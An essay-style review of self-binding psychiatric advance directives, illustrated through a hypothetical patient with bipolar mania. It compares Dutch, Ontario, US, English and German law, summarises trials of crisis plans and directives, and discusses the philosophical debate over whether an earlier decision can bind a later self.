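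The listed signs are also imperfect evidence that Ruth lacks capacity. Suppose she has shown three of them in each of ten separate weeks, and lacked capacity in eight. If the assessors rely on that record alone, they will find on the balance of probabilities that she lacks capacity every time, and will overrule her in the two weeks when she could have decided for herself. In practice, they would be applying a capacity-insensitive directive. If they also require fresh evidence from the interview, they will avoid some of those mistakes, but in some of the other eight weeks Ruth will persuade them that she has capacity when she doesn't.

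Gergel and Owen's proposal makes the assessment earlier and better informed, but it leaves a period in which the patient is visibly becoming ill and still has capacity. They would let her refuse during that period. They accept this drawback because they hold that someone with capacity must remain free to decide. Their model therefore does not provide for a person who wants to be stopped even then.

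### The Netherlands

Dutch patients' organisations campaigned for self-binding because a 1994 reform had made it hard to get compulsory treatment before someone became dangerous. An amending act (Staatsblad, 2006), which took effect in 2008, allowed hospitals to admit and treat unwilling patients who had agreed to it while competent. Since 2020 the rules have been in the Compulsory Mental Health Care Act (Wvggz).

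The act, published on the government site Officiële bekendmakingen, lets anyone aged 16 or over who can reasonably assess their interests make a declaration. The patient writes it with the clinician responsible for their care. It must describe the circumstances in which compulsory care is needed to prevent serious harm, the care to be given, its maximum duration, when it should end, how long the declaration is valid and which relatives to contact. An independent doctor or other designated expert certifies the patient's capacity. The patient, the clinician and the hospital's medical director all sign.

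Even with a declaration, compulsory care needs a judge's authorisation. A public prosecutor has to prepare the application, with a report from an independent psychiatrist. The judge normally hears the patient in person, and nobody can appeal against the ruling. A first authorisation lasts at most six months. According to Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, the judge has to find a mental disorder that creates a risk of harm, and compulsory care must be proportionate and a last resort. Harm includes serious financial damage, so debts like Ruth's can count.

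The procedure is badly suited to mania. The prosecutor has up to four weeks to decide whether to apply. A declaration speeds up only the next stage, when the judge must rule within three working days instead of the usual three weeks. The patient can ask to write her own plan for avoiding compulsory care, which can suspend the preparations for two weeks. The medical director may refuse this request if the risk of harm is too urgent, but a persuasive manic patient has a good chance of getting at least some of that delay.

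If a crisis develops faster than this, the mayor can order a crisis measure lasting up to three days. That requires an immediate threat of serious harm, which the patient had hoped to avoid. One psychiatrist told van Melle and colleagues that a patient can go "from zero to one hundred", and that the declaration is then a sham. A nurse practitioner described a case where everyone, including the court, agreed it was time to act, but the authorisation still did not come within three days.

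It is unclear whether a Dutch declaration applies only when the person lacks capacity. Gergel and Owen read the 2008 version as applying regardless of capacity, since it seemed to require only that the listed behaviour had occurred. The current chapter on declarations does not make incapacity a condition either. But Nauta and Meynen describe a general rule in the 2020 act that clinicians must respect a competent patient's objection unless her life is in danger or she poses a serious risk to others. If that rule also applies to patients with declarations, Ruth could still refuse in the early days, when she has capacity.

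Gloeckler and Scholten note that a patient who wants to amend or revoke the document must meet the same conditions as for making it, so she needs another capacity certificate and the signatures of her clinician and the medical director. This protects her from revoking it early in an episode, but it also means that she cannot simply tear it up while she is well, as she could under Gergel and Owen's model.

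Berghmans and van der Zanden (2012) argued in *Choosing to limit choice* that the older Dutch law had too many detailed rules, which threatened the patient empowerment it was meant to achieve. The 2020 act did not solve this problem, and Dutch clinicians rarely use declarations to provide compulsory care.

### Ontario

Ontario gives the power to someone the patient chooses. Section 50 of its *Substitute Decisions Act, 1992*, headed "Special provisions, use of force", covers powers of attorney for personal care.

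*What a Substitute Decision Maker Can and Cannot Do* (Balter, 2015) lists three special powers that the document may include. It can let the attorney use reasonable force to find out whether the patient is incapable. It can also let the attorney take her to a place for care or treatment and have staff detain and restrain her there. Finally, it can prevent her from asking the Consent and Capacity Board, the tribunal that reviews findings of incapacity, to look at her case.

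The patient must sign a statement that she understands these provisions and that they limit her power to revoke the document without an assessment. A capacity assessor must also certify that she was capable of agreeing to them. *Powers of Attorney for Personal Care*, a guide to these documents, says the assessor must assess her within 30 days of signing. It gives the example of someone with schizophrenia who knows he needs medication while he is taking it but resists it once he has stopped.

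The first of the three powers is useful when a patient refuses to let anyone assess her, which is a practical weakness of any capacity-sensitive directive. If Ruth locks her door, an assessor following Gergel and Owen's model needs some other legal power to get into the room. In Ontario, Ruth could have given her sister that power in advance.

The third power is much harder to defend. If the assessor is wrong about Ruth's capacity, the Board is the obvious place to challenge the assessment, but she may have signed away her right to do so. Her consent does not make the assessor more accurate. A time limit or a hearing protects a patient against other people's mistakes, and she cannot know in advance whether those mistakes will happen.

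### The United States

American law varies by state. In Washington, a person making a mental health advance directive chooses whether she will be able to revoke it while incapacitated. If she gives up that power and consents in the directive to admission, a hospital can admit her over her objection. A physician or similar clinician at the hospital must first examine her and agree with a second professional that she lacks capacity. The clinician must also find that she needs inpatient care and that no less restrictive treatment would be enough. If she has named an agent to decide for her, the agent must consent as well.

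She can immediately ask a court to release her. The hospital can hold her under the directive for no more than 14 days. After that, it must release her unless she agrees to stay or meets the state's test for involuntary detention. The same applies if she regains capacity sooner.

Under Virginia's Health Care Decisions Act, a patient's protest normally stops treatment, even if she lacks capacity. She can make an exception by expressly authorising an agent to consent over her later protest, so someone with nobody to appoint cannot bind herself in this way. When she signs, a doctor or another qualified clinician must attest that she is capable and understands the consequences. Two professionals must later find that she lacks capacity, and the agent can agree to psychiatric admission for at most ten days.

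The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for states, included a similar option in its Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act of 2023. A person can state that she may not revoke her mental health directive during a psychiatric event she specifies. She signs this provision separately, and two witnesses attest that she understood it and was acting freely. If she later objects to a finding that she lacks capacity, a second clinician or a court generally has to confirm the finding, unless the decision is urgent. The act has no force until a state enacts it. Delaware enacted it early, and its version took effect in 2025.

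| Law | Who signs? | Who decides that it applies? | Does an objection stop it? | Who reviews it, and how long can it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Patient, clinician and medical director, with an independent capacity certificate | A judge, on a prosecutor's application | Generally yes, if she has capacity | The judge, before treatment begins; six months at first |
| Ontario | Patient and capacity assessor | Whoever assesses her capacity; the attorney then acts | No, once she is incapable | The Consent and Capacity Board, unless she waived this |
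| Washington | Patient, before witnesses or a notary | Two professionals | No, if she chose this and lacks capacity | A court, if she applies; 14 days |
| Virginia | Patient, witnesses and an attesting clinician | Two professionals, then her agent | No, if she authorised this and lacks capacity | A court, if someone applies; ten days |
| Uniform Act | Patient and two witnesses | Clinicians or a court | It cannot revoke the directive during the specified event, but it can lead to a second capacity finding | A court, if someone applies |

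The American laws allow faster admission than the Dutch one because no judge has to approve it first. But a patient who objects has to start the court case herself, from a locked ward and in the middle of an episode. The short time limits partly make up for this, because a mistaken admission ends within two weeks even if nobody corrects it.

### What England, Wales and Germany lack

In England and Wales, Ruth could write the same document, but it would have no special legal effect. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to use existing law. Ruth would ask in advance to be assessed under the Mental Health Act when certain symptoms appear and she is likely to have lost capacity. Two doctors and a specialist social worker would still have to agree that she needed to be in hospital, but they could use her document when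 deciding.

They could also decide that she was not yet ill enough to be detained. Her triggers do not affect the legal threshold for detention, which P had been trying to change. She also has no assurance that anyone will come when her sister calls. Even an advance choice document will not oblige clinicians to detain her on her own terms.

In Germany, where advance refusals are binding even in psychiatry, a patient can also consent to treatment in advance. But if she objects at the time, doctors can treat her only if the ordinary legal criteria for involuntary treatment are met, and she cannot substitute her own. So German law gives her no better way than English law does to arrange in advance for treatment she may later refuse.

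### The safeguards experts recommended in 2023

Scholten's *Empfehlungen für die Implementierung von Odysseus-Verfügungen aus einer internationalen Perspektive* presents recommendations that researchers from Germany, the Netherlands and the UK agreed on after reviewing the literature and interviewing patients, relatives and professionals. The researchers would offer directives to people whose capacity comes and goes, who recover between episodes and who tend to refuse treatment in a crisis. Candidates should also understand their illness well and have been through compulsory treatment. The last condition means they know what they are consenting to, but it rules out someone who has had one terrible episode and wants to avoid ever being detained at a late stage.

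Patients should have help with drafting, and someone neutral, such as a peer worker, should moderate the discussion, mainly to protect against undue influence. In an account from Ruhr University Bochum, Scholten gives the example of a psychiatrist who favours a drug that the patient dislikes for its side effects. The patient, clinician and trusted person should all sign the finished document, and a secure digital system should make it available in a crisis. After any compulsory treatment, the three should meet to check whether staff followed the document.

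Clinicians could use the directive only if the circumstances it describes have occurred, the person lacks capacity and a judge has given permission. Gergel and Owen proposed that the patient add her own indicators of incapacity, but the experts left this optional. In *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 50 articles and likewise recommended pilot projects to test capacity-sensitive directives with independent review.

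These conditions would protect Ruth well against a mistaken admission. They could also reproduce the Dutch delays, since no one could act without both a finding of incapacity and a court order. Van Melle and colleagues repeat a proposal to speed up the court order, in which the patient's trusted person and her psychiatrist would apply together, and a judge would hear her and decide within 24 hours. This would require judges on call and a psychiatrist who can drop other work. It still wouldn't help a patient who is becoming ill but still has capacity.

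## Do psychiatric advance directives achieve what they are meant to?

Most of the randomised evidence suggests that helping people write a psychiatric advance directive or crisis plan makes compulsory admission less likely. The trials tested documents that mainly record preferences. Nobody appears to have run a trial of self-binding directives like Ruth's, so the evidence on those comes from surveys and interviews.

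### Trials of crisis plans and directives

*Effect of joint crisis plans on use of compulsory treatment in psychiatry* (Henderson, Flood and colleagues, 2004) reports a study of 160 people from eight community mental health teams in southern England. All had a psychotic illness or bipolar disorder and had been in hospital in the previous two years. The researchers gave half of them leaflets about services and the law and offered the other half a joint crisis plan. A project worker explained the idea at a first meeting, and the patient and the clinicians negotiated what should happen in a crisis at a second. The patient alone chose what went into the plan and how to word it.

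Over the next 15 months, clinicians used compulsory powers on 10 of the 80 people in the plan group and 21 of the 80 in the other group. The plan group's risk was about half as high, but with such small numbers the true reduction could plausibly be anything from 5% to 76%. Compulsion was also only a secondary outcome. The differences in the main outcomes, hospital admission and time spent in hospital, could have been due to chance. Detentions lasted about as long in both groups, so the plans seem to have prevented some detentions without shortening the rest.

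A larger trial called CRIMSON then tested the same kind of plan on 569 people with relapsing psychotic illness, from 64 teams in Birmingham, London, Lancashire and Manchester. *Randomised Controlled Trial of Joint Crisis Plans to Reduce Compulsory Treatment* (Barrett, Waheed and colleagues, 2013) reports that after 18 months, 18% of the plan group had been compulsorily admitted, compared with 20% of the control group. That difference could easily be due to chance, but patients in the plan group did get on better with their clinicians.

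*Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports a French trial in which peer workers helped people write directives. The 394 participants, from Lyon, Paris and Marseille, had schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder and had been through a compulsory admission in the past year. Half were offered as many meetings with a peer worker as they needed to draft a directive, and the peer worker could also help them discuss it with their psychiatrist. Within a year, 27% of this group had another compulsory admission, compared with 40% of the control group. At that rate, a service would have to offer this help to about eight people to prevent one of them from being compulsorily admitted again within a year.

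The psychiatrists knew which patients had been offered a peer worker, and this may have influenced their decisions about whom to detain. The peer-worker group also reported fewer symptoms and a greater sense of recovery, but these results are less reliable because about a third of participants missed the final interview.

In the main American trial, reported in *Facilitated psychiatric advance directives* (2006), Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues tested whether people with severe mental illness would write directives. They assigned 469 people either to a guided session on writing one or to written information. In the guided group, 61% completed a directive or appointed a proxy, compared with 3% of the others. A month later, the guided group also had better working relationships with their clinicians.

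Swanson's team went on to follow some patients for two years. Appel (2024), in *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia*, reports that the odds of coercive treatment, such as restraint or forced medication, were about half as high among the 147 who had completed directives as among the 92 who had not. But patients were not randomly assigned to these groups. Those who completed a directive may already have been better organised, or on better terms with their doctors, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison would provide.

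| Trial | People | Help offered | Compulsory admission or treatment, with and without the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern England, 2004 | 160 | Joint crisis plan, with a project worker as mediator | 13% and 27% over 15 months |
| CRIMSON, England, 2013 | 569 | Joint crisis plan, with a nurse as facilitator | 18% and 20% over 18 months |
| United States, 2006 | 469 | Guided session on writing a directive | Main results concerned completion: 61% and 3% |
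| France, 2022 | 394 | Directive written with a peer worker | 27% and 40% over 12 months |

Appel also cites two meta-analyses. One, from 2019, pooled the results of five trials and found that advance statements reduced the risk of compulsory admission by 25%. The other found a 23% reduction. If 20 in every 100 patients would otherwise have a compulsory admission, a 25% reduction would lower that number to 15. Both meta-analyses predate the French trial.

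Studies with other definitions and outcomes have found less evidence of benefit. *Zero Tolerance for Coercion?* describes a meta-analysis of shared decision-making, including crisis plans, that found only a weak association with fewer compulsory admissions across six trials. *Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare*, a 2024 review, found that help with treatment planning did better than the alternative on hospital admissions of any kind in two controlled studies and made no significant difference in nine.

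*A crisis planning and monitoring intervention to reduce compulsory hospital readmissions* (Johnson, Birken and colleagues, 2024) describes a further UK trial, a feasibility study that mainly tests whether a full trial would be practical.

### Why CRIMSON found no effect

CRIMSON is strong evidence against an effect as large as the one in the 2004 trial. Its odds ratio for compulsory admission was 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.59 to 1.38. The 2004 result corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.40, well outside that range. But a 25% reduction in risk, from 20% to 15%, would be an odds ratio of about 0.71, which is inside it. CRIMSON was designed to detect a fall from 30% to 15%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The trial is therefore compatible with the pooled estimates but gives them little support.

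A shortage of plans does not explain why the two English trials had different results. In the 2004 trial, 65 of the 80 people in the plan group (81%) received a plan. In CRIMSON, 221 of 285 (78%) completed the process, according to *Informed, advance refusals of treatment by people with severe mental illness*.

The way clinicians made the plans is a more plausible explanation. The main report of CRIMSON's results, *Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment* (2013), reports that some sites did not fully implement them. Staff also combined the planning meetings with routine clinical reviews that did not actively incorporate patients' preferences. A patient could leave with a completed plan that her psychiatrist had barely discussed with her.

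*Advance decision-making in mental health*, which proposes legal reforms for England and Wales, attributes the difference to clinicians' commitment. In the 2004 trial, most of the teams already knew the facilitator, a senior nurse, and most clinicians took an active part in the discussions. In CRIMSON, the facilitators did not know the teams, and many clinicians showed little interest. The article also describes CRIMSON's facilitators as less senior, but Barrett and colleagues call them senior mental health nurses, so familiarity probably mattered more than rank.

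This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known, and no trial has tested it by varying how involved clinicians are. The 2004 trial may also have overestimated the benefit, as small trials with striking results often do. In either case, CRIMSON may be the better guide for a health service deciding whether to offer plans to everyone, since the service would have to rely on similarly busy and sometimes unenthusiastic clinicians.

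Black patients may be an exception. CRIMSON's designers planned a separate analysis of this group because they expected it to have more compulsory admissions. Barrett and colleagues estimated at least a 90% probability that the plans were cost-effective for Black patients, but found no such evidence for White or Asian patients. They thought the differences were striking enough to justify further research. Black patients made up only 22% of the sample, so the finding is tentative.

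### How much the document itself matters

In the French trial, 107 of the 196 people in the peer-worker group wrote a directive. Only 29 of them used it in a crisis during the year, and clinicians complied with it in 22 cases. Yet the peer-worker group had 26 fewer people with a compulsory admission than the control group. Even if each of those 22 directives had prevented a compulsory admission, that would not account for the whole difference.

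Some of the benefit may therefore come from writing the directive, or simply from the peer worker's support. Tinland and colleagues suggest that patients become more willing to go into hospital voluntarily, which fits their figures. All 79 people hospitalised in the control group had at least one compulsory admission, whereas 17 of the 70 people hospitalised in the peer-worker group had only voluntary admissions.

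It is unclear who should help patients write their plans. Ruchlewska, Wierdsma and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Crisis Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits*, tested plans written with a patient advocate and plans written with a clinician. Tinland and colleagues say that trials had weaker results when advocates or researchers helped than when health professionals did. But they used peer workers in their own trial because patients may feel pressured by the people who treat them, and their result suggests that helpers need not be clinicians.

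Few people write a directive without help. Only 7% of the French control group did, although all had heard about directives and were free to write one. According to Appel, clinicians worry that patients will use directives to refuse all treatment, while many patients expect doctors to ignore what they write, and some are afraid even to mention that they have a directive. Nobody in Swanson's trial refused all treatment, so the clinicians' worry has little support.

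A completed directive is useless if staff cannot find it. *Integration of Psychiatric Advance Directives Into the Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Record* argues that training and peer support can increase the number of directives but cannot make them available in a crisis, and proposes storing them digitally.

### What patients think of self-binding directives

In all these trials, a compulsory admission counts against the plan. But if Ruth is admitted to hospital against her will because she asked for this in her directive, the directive has worked. A trial of self-binding directives would need to measure other outcomes, such as debts, the length of the episode or whether patients are glad afterwards. The earlier studies that van Melle and colleagues list used surveys, interviews and focus groups.

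The largest of these is the UK survey by Gergel and colleagues. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed it, 719 (77%) thought self-binding was a good idea, 90 (10%) did not, and 120 (13%) were undecided. The higher figure of 82% applies to the 565 people whose written reasons the researchers analysed. Undecided people were much less likely to give usable reasons, so the shares for and against self-binding are both higher in that group.

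Those 565 people were mostly women, white British and university-educated. Of them, 62% had been in hospital for their mental health, and 34% had been detained at least once. Having been detained did not seem to make people less supportive, since 36% of supporters had been detained, compared with 25% of opponents.

The wording of the question makes the result harder to interpret. It began "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea", which may have encouraged agreement. The rest was about whether an advance care plan should be respected even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode, with no mention of force or detention. Some supporters had these in mind, such as one who wrote that she gives staff permission to section (detain) her. Others may only have wanted staff to respect their choice of medication.

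The supporters' main reason was that illness distorts their thinking. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits (58 of the 463 supporters) or greater control over their lives (36). About half of the opponents had practical worries, for example that they might change their minds and forget to update the document. Others objected on principle, and one wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". A few wanted clinicians to be free to respond to the current illness instead of following a plan written earlier.

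One opponent enjoyed being manic and found it productive. This person did far more damage while depressed, but expected a psychiatrist to insist on treating both mania and depression. A directive that covered only depression would suit this person, if the psychiatrist agreed to write it.

Only twelve respondents worried that clinicians might use a directive before the patient had really lost capacity. Gergel and colleagues take this as evidence that the fear is exaggerated, since most respondents described a definite change in their thinking during an episode. But these were retrospective accounts of severe episodes. They may be accurate about those episodes but wrong about the first few days, when Ruth can laugh at herself and her sister is already on the phone. Most respondents also seemed to assume that they would lack capacity when staff overruled them, so the survey offers little support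 for capacity-insensitive directives.

### Interviews in the Netherlands and Germany

Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008, so van Melle and colleagues could interview people who had used them: seven patients, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. Patients said a directive gave them more say in their care and made compulsory treatment less humiliating. One said she "felt less small" because she had drawn up the plan herself. The policy expert thought simply having a directive gave some patients enough peace of mind to continue treatment at home.

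None of those interviewed raised the deeper ethical objections common among philosophers and lawyers, such as the loss of the right to change one's mind. Van Melle and colleagues suggest that these objections may not apply in practice, but they also warn about how they recruited participants. They reached patients through the professionals who treated them, and three of the seven patients also worked as peer experts in mental health services. The sample was therefore unlikely to include anyone who had bitterly regretted signing a directive.

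*Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* reports the views of six patients, six relatives, five professionals and five academics in Germany. German law has no special provision for self-binding, so they were mostly discussing a hypothetical arrangement. One patient had destroyed a great deal while manic, after colleagues tried and failed to have the patient committed, and often wished they had succeeded. Another thought that compulsory treatment would feel different afterwards because "I wanted it". Relatives hoped they would no longer have to make decisions alone.

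The Germans were more wary of early compulsory medication than of early admission. They also pointed out that clinicians might misjudge a patient's capacity and use the directive too soon, or wrongly decide that a recovered patient still lacks the capacity to revoke it. Most still thought the benefits outweighed the risks if somebody supervised how clinicians used the directives.

Few Dutch patients have used the law. Van Melle and colleagues describe completion rates as "very low" more than a decade after it took effect, and despite great effort they found only seven patients to interview. They had approached psychiatrists known for their experience with these directives, yet several of the professionals they interviewed had helped to write only one. Some professionals had never heard of the directives. One patient was shocked to learn that the option, which staff presented as new, had existed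 for years. Other interviewees blamed the time it takes to write a directive and the slow court procedure. Many patients have therefore never had a real chance to try self-binding, so low uptake does not show that patients reject it.

### Do preferences stay the same?

An advance decision is most useful if the person would still want the same thing when it takes effect. The best evidence on this comes from studies of physical illness. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma et al., 2014) reviewed studies that asked people more than once which treatments they would want near the end of life. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same.

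That leaves plenty of room for change. If each of five preferences in a document has an 80% chance of lasting until the document is needed, and they change independently, the chance that all five still hold is only 33%. Preferences tend to change together, so the chance is probably higher. Some apparent changes are also noise, since people do not always answer the same question the same way. Auriemma and colleagues could not combine the studies into a single estimate because the studies differed too much in their questions, follow-up times and definitions of stability.

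Preferences were more stable among seriously ill people than among older people in reasonable health, which is a good reason for a healthy person to review her document from time to time. They were also more stable among people who had already done some advance planning. Changes in health had no consistent effect. Refusals of treatment were more stable than requests for it, which gives some support to laws that treat refusals as more binding.

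These findings transfer poorly to psychiatry. The studies concerned treatments such as ventilation and could follow only people who were still able to answer. People who write a self-binding directive expect their preferences to change during an episode and then change back. To test this, researchers have to ask people after they recover.

### Do people later approve of compulsory treatment?

Many patients later approve of their involuntary admission, but estimates vary widely. Katsakou and Priebe (2006), in *Outcomes of involuntary hospital admission*, reviewed earlier studies and found that between 33% and 81% of patients later thought their admission justified or their treatment helpful. Priebe and colleagues (2010) interviewed 2,326 compulsory patients in 11 European countries. After three months, the share who thought their admission had been right ranged from 46% in one country to 86%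 in another. This range suggests that approval depends partly on a country's laws and hospitals, as well as on patients recovering their judgement.

Drop-out makes these figures less certain. In an English study, *Patients' views and readmissions 1 year after involuntary hospitalisation* (2009), Priebe and colleagues started with 1,570 compulsory patients. They interviewed half of them in the first week and about half of those again a year later, when 40% of those interviewed thought their admission had been justified. If the missing three quarters or so of the original group had all approved, the true figure would be about 85%, and if none of them had, about 10%. Patients who are angry with the hospital may be less willing to talk to researchers, but so may people who have recovered and want to forget their admission.

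Approval seems to be higher among people who regain capacity. *Retrospective views of psychiatric in-patients regaining mental capacity* (Owen and colleagues, 2009) found that 83% of such patients approved of the treatment decisions others had made for them. This study is the closest match to Ruth's situation, but its sample was small and the figure excludes patients who had not regained capacity.

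People can also accept they needed treatment and still resent how they got it. In an American study by Gardner and colleagues (1999), of the patients who said on admission that they did not need to be in hospital, about half later said they had needed it. They felt just as coerced as before and did not seem grateful.

None of these studies looked separately at people who had asked for compulsory treatment in advance. These people might well be more likely to approve of their treatment, since they chose the hospital and the drugs themselves, but they could also be angrier than other patients if staff ignored those choices. For someone deciding whether to sign, her own history is a better guide than these averages. If Ruth still resented both of her earlier admissions a year later, she would have little reason to think she would welcome the next one.

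## Why should an earlier decision bind a later self?

If a psychiatrist treats Ruth while she objects, he is choosing what she wrote in good health over what she is telling him now. Defenders of self-binding directives mostly justify this by appealing to her autonomy, meaning her right to run her own life. Their argument has four premises:

1. The Ruth who wrote the directive and the Ruth who now objects are the same person.
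2. A person's authority over her own life extends to times when she cannot exercise it.
3. During the episode, Ruth lacks the authority to revoke her directive.
4. When Ruth wrote it, she knew enough for her decision to cover what has now happened.

If all four are true, other people should follow the directive despite her present objection. If any of them is false, the psychiatrist may still have good reason to treat her, since she is ill and the treatment has worked before. But he would then be acting on his own view of what is good for her, and her directive would only be evidence about that.

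### The arguments that recur

Stephenson and colleagues counted how many of their 50 articles, the earliest from 1981, mention each reason for or against self-binding directives.

| Reasons in favour | Articles | Reasons against | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| They promote the patient's autonomy | 38 | They diminish the patient's autonomy | 26 |
| They promote wellbeing and reduce harm | 24 | They are too hard to put into practice | 21 |
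| They improve relationships with clinicians and family | 15 | Capacity is hard to assess | 18 |
| They make coercion easier to justify | 14 | They rest on doubtful ideas about personal identity | 18 |
| Patients and clinicians support them | 6 | They are hard to legislate for | 17 |
| They reduce coercion | 5 | They harm the patient | 3 |

The counts include reasons that an article mentions only to reject, so they show which reasons are discussed but not which side has more support. Only seven of the articles gave empirical evidence for their conclusions.

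Both sides put autonomy first, partly because the word has two meanings. It can mean living by one's considered values and long-term plans, or being able to do what one wants at the moment. Treating Ruth over her objection protects her autonomy in the first sense and damages it in the second. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that anyone considering a directive should ask which kind of autonomy matters more to her. That is sensible advice, but it cannot settle the dispute, because Ruth would answer while she was well and might answer differently when manic. Someone still has to explain why the earlier answer should count.

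### Is she still the same person?

Fifteen of the articles question whether a past self's wishes should take priority over a present self's. This doubt draws on a philosophical tradition that ties identity to psychology. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Derek Parfit (1973) argued that being the same person over time consists only of physical and psychological continuity, which come in degrees.

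Two stages of a life are psychologically connected if they share things like memories, intentions and character traits. They are continuous if a chain of these connections links them, even if they share almost nothing directly. Suppose a woman keeps 90% of her memories and traits from each year to the next. After ten years she has about 35% of the original ones, and after thirty years about 4%, but she is still continuous with her earlier self. Parfit thought that past commitments may bind less when the direct connections become weak, because we can regard the later self as distinct from the one who made the commitments.

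His best-known example, quoted in Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016), is a young Russian with socialist ideals who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but fears his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think he has ceased to exist.

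Parfit thought the wife could reasonably feel bound by this promise even when her middle-aged husband asks her to break it, because only the young man could have released her, and in a sense he no longer exists. *Parfit and the Russians* treats the case as an illustration of how his account of persons changes the concept of a promise. But the case does little to justify binding a later self, because if the middle-aged man is a different person, the young man was giving away land that would belong to someone else.

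The lawyer Rebecca Dresser used the same idea to argue against advance directives. If an illness replaces one person with another, a directive lets the first person decide what happens to the second. According to *Descendants and Advance Directives*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan called this "the slavery argument", and David DeGrazia called it "the someone-else problem".

Buchanan, in *Advance directives and the personal identity problem*, replied by asking how much continuity a person needs to survive. If the threshold is high, the Russian becomes a new person when he loses his ideals, and his debts and marriage ought to lapse along with his promises, which few people would accept. If the threshold is low, a person survives almost any change of character, and only catastrophic brain damage ends her existence. But such damage also destroys the abilities that make someone a person. So either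 the person who wrote the directive has survived, and it governs her own life, or she has not, and no new person has taken her place.

Even if the earlier person no longer exists, a successor may have taken her place, such as a patient who can feel pain and enjoy music. Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that the earlier person keeps "something like a property right" over this successor, much as people may decide what happens to their own corpses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* calls the extension to conscious beings controversial. Unlike the patient, a corpse has no experiences for the decision to affect.

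DeGrazia challenged an earlier step in the objection. Someone who loses the abilities of a person ceases to exist only if being a person is essential to what we are. If each of us is essentially a simpler kind of conscious mind, we could lose those abilities and still exist. This weakens the objection but doesn't defeat it, because on a psychological account of identity, a change that drastic might still bring a new individual into existence.

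Jeff McMahan accepted that the same individual survives dementia but doubted how much follows from this. Each of us has a special, self-interested concern for our own future. McMahan argued that this concern should weaken as the psychological ties between two stages of a life weaken, even within one life. The earlier self's interests then carry less weight as interests of the later one. (He still sided with the earlier self over whether to prolong life in severe dementia, partly because hers was the longer and more unified part of the life.)

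DeGrazia answered that the earlier self can have strong reason to care about the later stage if she sees it as a true part of her life story. Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, objects that this makes rational concern for the future a matter of choice, since a person can't acquire that kind of concern for a stranger by including him in her life story.

The identity objection is much weaker for mania than for dementia. During her episode, Ruth remembers her clients, speaks her languages and recognises her sister. If she were a different person that week, Ruth would not owe the money for the harpsichord. She also recovers within a fortnight, with nearly all the memories and values she had when she wrote the directive. Gligorov and Vitrano (2011) make a similar distinction, arguing that earlier wishes may become obsolete when illness has greatly changed someone's psychology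 and her autonomy cannot be restored, but Ruth's autonomy can be restored.

McMahan's point still has some merit. A psychiatrist should not treat the manic Ruth's distress as unreal merely because Ruth agreed to the admission when she was well. Her distress is a reason to use less force and to keep the admission short.

### Authority over a later time

Surgeons routinely rely on a patient's earlier consent during hours when she is under anaesthetic and cannot decide anything. Philosophers use the term precedent autonomy for the authority that a person's earlier competent choices are supposed to have once she can no longer choose competently.

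The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes carrying out a decision the patient made from working out what she would have decided. The usual legal ranking puts her directive first, a reconstruction of what she would have decided, based on her known values, second, and a general judgement of her interests last. The ranking is based on the assumption that if doctors must respect a patient's choices while she can make them, they should continue to do so as best they can once she no longer can.

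Dresser objected that a decision about care can affect only the present and the future, so it is too late to serve interests that a patient had when she signed an advance decision but no longer has. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied that some interests do not depend on whether a person still feels them, which is why it can make sense to carry out a dead person's wishes.

That reply makes sense of precedent autonomy, but unlike Ruth, neither the surgical patient nor the dead person is objecting. The entry notes that lawyers first developed directives for conditions such as permanent unconsciousness, in which the patient has no present wishes that could conflict with the earlier ones. One can accept that Ruth's decisions govern her while she is asleep but doubt that they still do when she is shouting at a nurse.

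Defenders can point out that people need to make plans that outlast their moods. A person who could never commit her future self could not take out a mortgage or bring up a child. But these commitments mostly work by penalizing a later change of mind. A borrower who stops paying may lose his house, but the bank cannot detain him until he changes his mind. So the need to plan supports some power to bind oneself, but it does not settle whether others may use force to hold a person to an earlier decision.

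John Stuart Mill held that the state should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery, because he would be using his liberty to give up all his later liberty. Several authors in the 2023 review apply this argument to self-binding directives. Ruth's directive differs from such a contract because it lasts at most 21 days and she can cancel it when she is well. It may even leave her with more freedom overall. If she faced a 70% chance of a 40-day detention without early treatment, her expected loss would be 28 days, compared with the 12 she spent in hospital.

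Counting days is a crude measure of liberty, and someone who hates confinement may care more about who decides than about how long it lasts. Stephenson and colleagues argue more convincingly that Mill's objection seems to apply only to capacity-insensitive directives, which take effect whether or not the person has capacity. If Ruth already lacks the capacity to decide about treatment, the directive does not take that capacity away.

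### Can a promise to oneself bind?

A promise normally gives the person who receives it the power to release the person who made it. If Ruth promises to visit her sister, only her sister can release her. If Ruth promises herself something, she both makes and receives the promise, so she could release herself whenever she liked, and it is hard to see how she was ever bound. If her directive is a promise of this kind, her objection on the ward seems to be a valid release.

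The Russian escapes the puzzle by treating his later self as someone else, who has no power to release his wife. But he then has trouble explaining what right he had to commit that other man's property. A less drastic answer is that releasing someone from a promise requires capacity. While Ruth is manic, she cannot validly release herself from her promise, just as she cannot validly sell her flat. She can do either once she recovers, so the promise binds her for exactly the weeks it was meant to cover.

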